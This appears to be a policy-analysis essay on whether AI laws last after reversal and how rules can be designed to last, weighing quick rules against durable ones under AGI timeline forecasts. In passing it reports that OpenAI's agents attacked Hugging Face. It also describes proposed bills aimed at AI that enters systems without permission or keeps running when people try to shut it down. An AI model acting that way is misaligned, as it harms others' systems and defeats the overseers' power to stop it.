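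On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The signatories were xAI and five companies that had made pledges to Biden's White House in 2023: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The accord could mean that the norm of making such pledges has returned under a president who revoked Biden's AI order. But it came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when any administration might have wanted a public promise, so the 2023 pledges deserve little credit for it. The accord is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

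### Personnel: where the staff went

There seems to be no public count of where the AI specialists hired under Biden's order went, and the known moves have been both into and out of government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The same month, 21 employees of the former US Digital Service, which had helped recruit AI specialists, resigned together in protest at the Department of Government Efficiency's work. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, moved the other way. The 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues lists her as an OpenAI employee.

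Whether skills stay in public service matters. A former official who joins a developer may improve its safety tests, but the company decides what to test and publish based on its own priorities. The skills of the testers who stayed at the renamed American centre are part of its surviving capacity, so an evaluator who has already scored that capacity should not count them again.

Measuring the value that survives through former staff would require a list of everyone in an office the day before a reversal and a record of their jobs one and three years later. Suppose a revocation ends the jobs of 100 specialists, and two years later 40 of them test AI for another public body. If 25 would have been doing such work even without the original programme, the programme gets credit for 15 people. These numbers are invented, but many people post their job histories online, so real ones should be fairly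 easy to collect.

### Reasons for doubt

Almost any later success can look like a result of an earlier policy that was reversed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the revoked order set an "important precedent" by showing that governments could administer reporting based on computing. The evidence for this is thin, because the Commerce Department ran only one survey. The article also accepts that nobody knows how accurate such reports would be if companies had reason to mislead.

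The FRONTIER Act shares the order's number, but it has more immediate causes. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, one of the bill's supporters in Congress traces it to a bipartisan House task force and to the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model.

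The value of a law can also be counted more than once if several efforts contributed to it. By the earlier estimate, SB 53 is worth about 2.3 units over ten years. Biden's order, the company pledges, the failed SB 1047 campaign and the SB 53 campaign may each have been necessary for the law to pass. But an evaluator who gave all four full credit would count a total of 9.2 units, four times what the law is worth.

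Residual value can also be negative. The veto of SB 1047 may have taught legislators that supporting a duty of care is politically risky. SB 53 dropped that duty, Utah's bill did not include one, and New York's negotiators removed the RAISE Act's ban on releasing dangerous models. Some legislators may have thought these requirements unwise, so the pattern is only suggestive. In the ten-year example, a residual of minus 10 per cent would cut the win's value from 4.6 years to 4.3. An evaluator who has already lowered the chances of later laws because of backlash should not subtract its effect again.

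### A rule for giving credit

An evaluator should credit residual value only when a claim has all of the following:

- a named channel, meaning the specific clause, promise or person that carried the effect
- a dated trace, such as a committee analysis or a job record from the time, and not a later recollection
- a counterfactual, meaning an estimate of what would have happened without the reversed policy

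The order's threshold had its influence through the definition of a covered model, and the evidence is the committee analysis of April 2024. Without the order, California would probably have used some other computing threshold. Suppose the order also made the subject respectable enough to raise SB 53's chance of passing by 5 percentage points. It would then get credit for 0.05 × 2.3, or about 0.1 units. The SB 1047 campaign gets about half a unit if it brought the law forward by three years. That leaves 1.7 units for the pledges, SB 53's own sponsors and everyone else, and the total never exceeds 2.3.

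The claim that the order proved reporting workable deserves no credit until there is evidence that a later official relied on the 2024 survey when designing a new rule.

A trace of influence is not enough without evidence that the later policy depended on the earlier one, because politicians cite precedents that help them win votes. When Sen. Scott Wiener's office made the case for SB 1047, it mentioned Biden's order, which shows that the order was useful to cite but not that the bill depended on it. The rule also misses influence that leaves no documents, such as a phone call between two legislators' aides. An evaluator who suspects a lot of undocumented influence can report a separate, higher estimate that includes it.

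While a policy is still in force, no one can observe what would remain after its reversal. For the years after a reversal, a default of 0 to 10 per cent of the policy's yearly effect seems fair. This adds at most 0.3 years in the ten-year example. A higher figure needs a specific reason, such as another state already drafting a bill from the same text.

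## Why do some reforms last, and how can AI rules be written to last?

Political scientists offer two main explanations for why some reforms last. One is that a policy builds its own support, because companies adapt to it and its beneficiaries organise to defend it. The other is that most people stop paying attention. The first is more useful to someone writing an AI rule, because a drafter can help create defenders but can't make the public lose interest in AI.

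### How a policy builds support

Policy feedback occurs when a policy changes the politics that decide its future. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, described how policies give people resources and reasons to organise. After the American Civil War, veterans who received pensions began to campaign for better ones. In Sweden, unions ran the unemployment funds, which gave workers a reason to join and made the unions stronger.

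Policies also lead people to make commitments that are expensive to undo. Since 1939, US Social Security has paid pensioners out of current workers' contributions. Moving to private savings would make one generation pay twice, for its parents' pensions and for its own. Pierson argued that this partly explains why Ronald Reagan could not restructure public pensions. In Britain, Conservative and Labour governments alternated in the 1960s and 1970s, so no large earnings-related scheme had time to mature. Margaret Thatcher could then shift much of the provision to private pensions.

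In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik argued that lasting reforms destroy the arrangements that supported the old policy. His clearest example of success is US airline deregulation. Before 1978, a federal board decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress removed those controls and set a date for closing the board. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* recounts how airlines then changed their prices and networks. To bring back the old system, a later Congress would have had to rebuild the regulator and make the airlines undo those changes.

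The Tax Reform Act of 1986 did not last as well. It removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but members of Congress still had the same reasons to grant new ones. By 2005 they had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, according to a Democracy Journal review of Patashnik's book. Patashnik and Zelizer note in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that even George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president.

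These cases are persuasive, but they are hand-picked. Pierson himself wrote that nobody knew how common such feedback was.

### The pandemic benefits

In March 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit from a maximum of $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones. For the first time, the poorest families could receive the full amount. Child poverty fell by 46 per cent that year, to the lowest rate on record, partly because of other relief payments. The expansion covered only the 2021 tax year. Many Democrats expected it to become so popular that Congress would have to renew it, but Congress let it lapse. Extra weekly unemployment benefits, cut earlier from $600 to $300, also ended in 2021.

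The benefits lapsed partly because they had expiry dates, so supporters needed a new majority to keep them while opponents only had to wait. Employers also had reason to oppose some of them, because larger benefits let workers turn down badly paid or unsafe jobs. The people who gained were scattered and had little time to organise.

Galvin and Thurston, in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, had already warned that new policies do not automatically build support. The pandemic benefits are an imperfect test of this because Congress wrote them as temporary, but they show that a policy can do a lot of good quickly and still not last.

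Some policies help to bring about their own end. This can happen when a policy imposes unexpected losses on organised groups, when politicians rally voters who fear losing something they have, or when the policy's flaws prompt people to develop alternatives. For example, farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups all supported the EU's early biofuel policies, but some turned against them after learning how biofuels affected land use and food prices. The EU then reduced its support but did not end it.

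Colorado's 2024 AI Act is partly a case of this. It placed duties on companies in many industries, and when those companies complained, legislators had a less burdensome alternative, which was to require notices. Pierson cites a similar reaction to the American regulations of the early 1970s, which covered so many industries that executives began to see their interests as shared and formed or revived business lobbies. A law aimed at a few frontier developers should therefore provoke narrower opposition than Colorado's did. But those developers are rich, and Colorado's governor had doubts about his state's law from the start, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

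### If attention fades

Freitas-Groff's finding that interest fades after a vote supports the second explanation. Patashnik seems to believe the opposite. According to Democracy Journal, his cases illustrate that reforms usually erode when nobody keeps watching them.

The two findings are compatible, partly because they measure different things. Freitas-Groff counted any version of a policy that was still operating, so the 1986 tax reform could count as a survivor despite the thousands of changes to it. Voters also stop paying attention to a rule, while a company that loses money under it usually doesn't. Nobody reopens a rule that has no such opponents, but opponents may find it easier to change a rule once the public has stopped watching.

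The rule that federal agencies list their AI uses each year has few passionate defenders but no determined opponents, and it has survived two changes of party. Its survival fits Freitas-Groff's account better than Pierson's, although Congress has also made the lists a legal requirement.

California's SB 53 will always have opponents with a stake in it, because the largest developers will still care about the law after voters lose interest. As public attention fades, open repeal should become less likely and quiet weakening more likely, for example through a higher revenue threshold or a narrower definition. An evaluator who expects this should use a lower hazard rate for later years, but also assume that less of the law's effect remains.

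California, New York and Illinois share a template, so a developer can prepare once for all three laws. Feedback theory predicts that each state that copies the template will make it harder for other states to depart from it. Pierson lists such coordination among the forces that lock a policy in. The template may therefore outlast the politicians who wrote it, but it may also be hard to strengthen.

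### Design choices

The first choice is between a statute and an executive order. Thrower notes in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* that a president can revoke an order by issuing another, as happened to Biden's 2023 order. She found that orders written during conflict between the president and Congress last longer, which she attributes to their higher quality and broader consensus. Statutes can be undone too, and Colorado replaced its statute before any of the duties applied. A statute is safest when it requires an action, as the law behind the agencies' lists does, and when the duty starts before opponents can regroup.

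Long-term funding is hard to secure because both the bill on the American testing centre and the EU's rules for its AI Office leave the amount to yearly budgets. A fee that developers paid directly to the regulator would avoid the yearly vote, and programmes with their own income usually get less scrutiny from budget officials. But the fee could make the regulator depend on the companies it supervises. It also would not have prevented the American centre's main loss in 2026, when officials stopped it from publishing even though its budget grew.

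Airline deregulation lasted partly because companies invested in the new system. SB 53 requires little investment. A developer that stopped updating its safety plan would save only some staff time, so few companies would lose anything if the law disappeared. The EU's high-risk rules required more investment, but postponing them gave companies a reason not to prepare early.

Early costs can also backfire. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, and charged the beneficiaries for it. Many wealthier pensioners already had the coverage, and Congress repealed the law almost immediately. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that the 2010 Affordable Care Act had a similar weakness, because some of its costs were visible at once while some of its main benefits took three or four years to arrive. The act survived but lost several of the parts meant to control costs.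 Lawmakers writing AI rules should therefore favour early costs that leave a company with something useful, such as better security for its model weights, over payments that buy it nothing.

The greatest weakness of a law against catastrophic risk is that the people it benefits don't know when it has spared them from an accident. Patashnik described the same problem for public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease. Rules that protect children from chatbots have more obvious defenders, because parents can see the harm. But adding such protections to a frontier AI bill may not be enough to get it passed. Utah's HB 286 combined the two and died, while a separate chatbot bill by the same author passed the House.

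Cross-party support helps a law last more than a large majority does. In the same Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik cited research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead finding that later Congresses are more likely to repeal laws that only one party supported, regardless of how many members voted for them. SB 53's large majority in the California Assembly is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because Democrats dominate that chamber. The federal FRONTIER Act has a sponsor from each party, which is a better sign, but a sponsor's support doesn't guarantee the party's. HB 286 had a Republican author in a Republican state, and the Republican White House still opposed it.

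But a study by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, which Patashnik and Zelizer discuss, found that laws passed when one party controlled the whole government were more likely to keep their original form, perhaps because that party needed fewer awkward compromises. Ideally, a law would be coherent and also win some votes from the other party, but legislators can rarely arrange both.

A private right to sue can keep a law working when officials lose interest. Only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the 2024 AI Act, so little could prevent its suspension once he agreed to it. If rejected job applicants had been able to sue, his agreement might not have been enough. But companies fight hardest against provisions that allow lawsuits. The strongest liability provisions of SB 1047 were left out of SB 53, whose whistleblower protections are a narrower and perhaps more durable alternative.

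Auditors might help AI rules last, as Swedish unions did for unemployment insurance, because people who earn a living from running a policy have a reason to defend it. From 2028, the Illinois law will provide income for auditors. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute's request that Congress delay preemption is a hint of how they might behave. In New York City, however, the presence of auditors did not make the city enforce its law. Auditors also have more reason to defend the requirement to hire them than to defend rigorous audits.

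If a regulator can adjust technical thresholds, legislators don't have to reopen the whole law when the technology changes. The FRONTIER Act would allow its computing threshold to be raised but not lowered. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that the losers of a legislative fight often get some of their preferences into the text. New York's new office has wider power to write rules, so it could strengthen the state's definitions as well as weaken them. The choice of its director therefore matters more, because delegation protects a law from a hostile legislature but exposes it to a hostile appointee.

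International commitments are harder for one government to abandon if they are legally binding. None of the 27 EU governments can repeal the AI Act alone. Even so, the EU agreed on the Digital Omnibus only eight months after the Commission proposed it. By contrast, any company could drop the promises it made at the 2024 Seoul summit without asking anyone.

### When a rule should be easy to reverse

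Durable rules can also lock in mistakes. Pierson gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which stayed the standard because it was already well established when more efficient layouts appeared, although economists dispute how much better those were. California's narrow definition of an incident, which New York adopted, may be such a mistake, and each new law that copies it makes it harder to correct.

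Rules can also go out of date without anyone changing them. Better algorithms could allow developers to train dangerous models using less computing power than the threshold. Cheaper computing could push many smaller companies over the threshold, although SB 53's revenue test would spare most of them its heavier duties.

Legislators can plan for a rule to be reconsidered by adding a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless they renew it, or a scheduled review, in which officials reconsider the rule but it stays in force unless someone acts to change it. American legislatures usually find it easier to block bills than to pass them, so gridlock, which normally protects an existing law, can end one that has a sunset clause.

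Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that legislators who must put end dates on some programmes should choose those whose beneficiaries will fight for renewal, such as dental care for pensioners. Programmes with weaker defenders should be as permanent as possible and last at least a decade, because most of the danger comes in the first ten years. Duties to prevent catastrophic risk belong in the second group, as does the American testing centre, whose proposed authorisation would end after five years. Even a popular benefit can fail to win renewal, as the child tax credit shows.

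In the earlier ten-year example, a state AI law added 4.6 counterfactual years. If that law expired after three years unless renewed, it would add 3.1 years with a 50 per cent chance of renewal and 4.3 with a 90 per cent chance. Both figures assume that an equivalent law passed later in the losing state would have no expiry date.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the rule is to be a mistake. Suppose a rule has a 70 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good a year and a 30 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Over ten years, its expected value is 40 units. Now suppose it expires after three years unless legislators renew it for the other seven, everyone can tell by then whether it works, and legislators never renew a harmful rule. The expiry date raises the expected value if they would renew a good rule more than 57 per cent of the time. If the rule had a 90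 per cent chance of being good, they would have to renew it at least 89 per cent of the time. Both thresholds are higher if legislators sometimes repeal harmful permanent rules, as they do in practice.

Easy reversal is most valuable for rules that require a specific technical method, because that method may prove useless within a few years. It is less valuable for reporting duties, which cost little and produce the evidence legislators need to correct other rules. It is also a poor choice when the harm a rule is meant to prevent can't be undone, because a lapse at the wrong moment could do more damage than years of unnecessary compliance.

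There is a strong case for giving federal preemption an expiry date. Permanent preemption would stop states from trying alternatives while nobody knows which rules work. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no end date, unlike the one in the June 2026 draft. Congress could instead make preemption end if the federal duties lapse or the federal government stops enforcing them. States would then get their powers back without another vote in Congress.

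## Do short AI timelines favour quick policy wins or durable ones?

The ten-year totals so far count every year of a rule equally. That suits a rule on hiring software, which protects about as many job applicants in one year as in the next. But a rule against a particular danger, such as the first AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon, may provide most of its benefit during a critical period of a few years, and nobody knows when that will be.

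An evaluator can deal with this by weighting each year:

> Critical-period value = chance that the period falls in a given year × chance that the rule is in force if it does, summed over the years

The words "if it does" are there because the critical period can change a rule's prospects. A frightening incident might persuade legislators to keep a rule they were about to repeal, and an ordinary survival curve would not reflect that.

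### A quick rule and a durable one

Suppose Rule A takes effect at once but has a hazard rate of 25 per cent a year. Rule B has a hazard rate of 3 per cent a year, but its duties start after two years. Both rates are continuous and run from the day of signing. For simplicity, assume the critical period will come in year 1, year 3 or year 8.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 8 | Value of Rule A | Value of Rule B |
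|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Rule A is in force | 78% | 47% | 14% | | |
| Chance that Rule B is in force | 0% | 91% | 79% | | |
| Early weights | 60% | 20% | 20% | 59% | 34% |
| Late weights | 30% | 30% | 40% | 43% | 59% |

Rule A is better under the early weights and Rule B is better under the late ones. The two are equally good when year 1 has a 41 per cent chance of being the critical year and the remaining probability is split equally between the other two years.

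Rule B's start date matters more than its lifetime. With the early weights, making the rule impossible to repeal would raise its value from 34 to 40 per cent, while starting it at once would raise its value to 92 per cent. Even with the late weights, the figures are 70 and 88 per cent. Advocates with a little bargaining power left should probably use it to get an earlier start before they seek protection against repeal.

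The counterfactual also favours the quick rule, because a place without a rule has more time to adopt one by year 8 than by year 1. With a catch-up rate of 8 per cent, Rule B's lead under the late weights shrinks from 16 points to about 3.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on dividing effort between early and late scenarios, multiplies each scenario's probability by how much a given strategy would achieve if that scenario came true. If a rule would do twice as much good in year 1 because few other safeguards would exist by then, Rule A would beat Rule B by 51 to 45 per cent even under the late weights. Forethought doubts that early scenarios always deserve the larger multiplier, so an evaluator should have a reason specific to the rule for using one.

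### Forecasts of when it might come

The weights have to come from forecasts, and forecasters are predicting different events. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses two milestones. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate all white-collar work.

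*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost.

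AI timeline forecasts refer to different kinds of AI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports an estimate from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed by Robert Wiblin, gave a date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science. The forecasting website Metaculus asks about a weaker and a stronger kind of general AI, and the stronger kind must be able to assemble a model car.

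| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | Human-level cognition | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weaker general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Stronger general AI | October 2032 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
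| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |

The institute's dates make AGI seem closer than the experts' overall estimates imply, because they apply only if AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thinks is 80 per cent likely. Experts gave a 25 per cent chance of arrival by 2039 on that condition, so the overall chance by then is about 20 per cent.

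The AI Futures dates depend on a different assumption, that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A rule that slowed development would delay the critical period, so the rule would need to stay in force longer.

These forecasts can also change faster than a legislature can act. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Then METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Even the fastest of the AI Futures forecasts in August had put the chance of that much acceleration from AI by November below 4 per cent. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Eli Lifland as saying that his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. An advocate who chose between Rule A and Rule B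 in the summer might have changed her mind by the autumn.

Recent evidence favours the forecasters who expected faster progress on benchmarks, though less clearly on real work. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

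By contrast, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He reports that the length of task AI could complete on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the fast forecasts implied. Zvi, who expects rapid progress, still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent.

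Someone who trusts both groups equally might average a 50 per cent chance before 2028 with one close to zero, which gives 25 per cent. That is well below the 41 per cent at which Rule A would match Rule B, so Rule B is better. If the rule would do twice as much good in 2027 as later, the weight on 2027 rises to 40 per cent and the two are nearly equal.

A rule's critical period depends on what the rule governs, and may not match any of these dates. For a rule on how companies use AI in their own research, the right milestone may be the Superhuman AI Researcher. For a rule against AI hacking, the critical period has arguably begun, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

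### Legislating while attention lasts

The usual argument for moving quickly is that public attention may fade. Besides the exit polls, one sign of that attention is that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers in November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Another is a new cross-party AI safety caucus, which Lau and colleagues report already has more than two dozen House members. If interest fades, as it did after the referendums that Freitas-Groff studied, a bill that could pass in 2027 might not pass in 2029. But attention to AI may well grow if its capabilities do, in which case advocates would lose less support by waiting, though the public would be exposed to more risk.

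The argument against rushing is that a hasty rule may use up the one chance to legislate. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Hassabis expects AGI within three years but still said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". He also reportedly warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raise safety standards, which is hard to reconcile with waiting.

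The strength of this reply depends on whether the quick rule blocks a better one. If passing Rule A means giving up Rule B, advocates should still take Rule A under the early weights. Under the late weights, holding out makes sense only if Rule B has more than a 73 per cent chance of passing, which few bills have. If both rules can pass and their risks are independent, having both is worth 82 per cent with the early weights and 85 per cent with the late ones, far more than either alone.

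State legislatures have often had a second chance, although New York and Colorado used theirs to weaken their laws. The objection is strongest for federal law, because Congress passes fewer laws and a federal ceiling could take away the states' second chances. It is stronger still if Rule A, the quick rule, is harmful, because this calculation assumes that it does some good whenever it is in force.

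### Capacity and triggers

Capacity, such as trained testers and a regulator that can expand, is one win that is useful whenever the critical period comes. The Commerce Department could survey AI developers soon after Biden's order because it already had the staff and the legal power, whereas the EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because national authorities weren't ready. An office that exists before a law passes can therefore shorten the delay that took away much of Rule B's value.

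Ord told Wiblin that governments should hedge against early AI while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that people who take the uncertainty seriously should spread their collective work across early and late dates. A commenter in the essay's discussion thread, *broad timelines*, replied that work aimed at short timelines transfers well to longer ones, while the reverse is less true. The invented rules fit that reply, as Rule A scores 43 per cent under the late weights and Rule B scores 34 per cent under the early ones. A less fragile Rule B with a shorter delay would reverse the comparison.

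Legislators can also pass laws now that give officials powers to use only when AI reaches a certain capability or causes a certain harm. Crowell & Moring describes several proposals. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines the systems it targets partly by their abilities, including speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a person tries to shut them down.

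Suppose Rule C creates such a power at once and has a hazard rate of 5 per cent, but officials would use the power in time in only half of cases. Rule C is then worth 44 per cent with the early weights and 41 per cent with the late ones, so its value barely depends on the forecast. It would match the better of Rules A and B under both sets of weights only if officials used the power in time in at least 73 per cent of cases.

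A shutdown power that can be used only after a catastrophe can't prevent the first one. A capability trigger needs someone to measure the capability, and the American testing centre isn't publishing its assessments. The trigger can also be defined too loosely. Today's models arguably already speed up AI research and have entered systems without permission, so a threshold based only on those two abilities might cover products already on sale.

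Most of these powers would also let an official choose whether to act, much as the Defense Production Act let Trump's administration stop asking companies for reports. If the critical period comes in 2027 or 2028, Trump's appointees will hold every federal power of this kind. If it comes later, the 2028 election matters more. Advocates who give more weight to the early years should therefore prefer duties that apply automatically, such as the audits of AI-driven research that Representative Lori Trahan has added to her new version of the FRONTIER Act.

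### Laws that start in 2027 and 2028

New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect in January 2027, in time for all but the earliest critical periods. The Illinois audits start a year later. On the AI Futures forecast, AI able to do all white-collar work has a 35–65 per cent chance of arriving before the first audit.

Suppose the critical period has an even chance of falling in 2027 or in 2030, and the audit duty has a hazard rate of 10 per cent, counting 2027 as year 1. The duty's critical-period value is then 34 per cent. Halving the hazard rate would raise that to 41 per cent, and starting the duty a year earlier, in time for 2027, would raise it to 79 per cent. Even if the hurried start made the audits only 40 per cent as effective in 2027, the value would be 52 per cent. If 2027 has only a 5 per cent chance, halving the hazard rate is the better option. The duty is then worth 64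 per cent as written, 68 per cent with the earlier start and 78 per cent with half the hazard rate.

The same weights increase the potential loss from the FRONTIER Act as introduced, which would preempt state laws a year before its main federal duties apply. When SB 53's value was spread over ten years, that gap removed at most 8 per cent of it. If Congress passed the bill at the start of 2027 and half the weight fell on that year, the gap could remove up to 40 per cent. Trahan's rewritten version avoids this loss because states could keep stricter laws. If Congress goes back to barring stricter state laws, delaying preemption until the federal duties apply would prevent most of the loss under the fast forecasts. The industry would stay under state rules it already follows for one more year.
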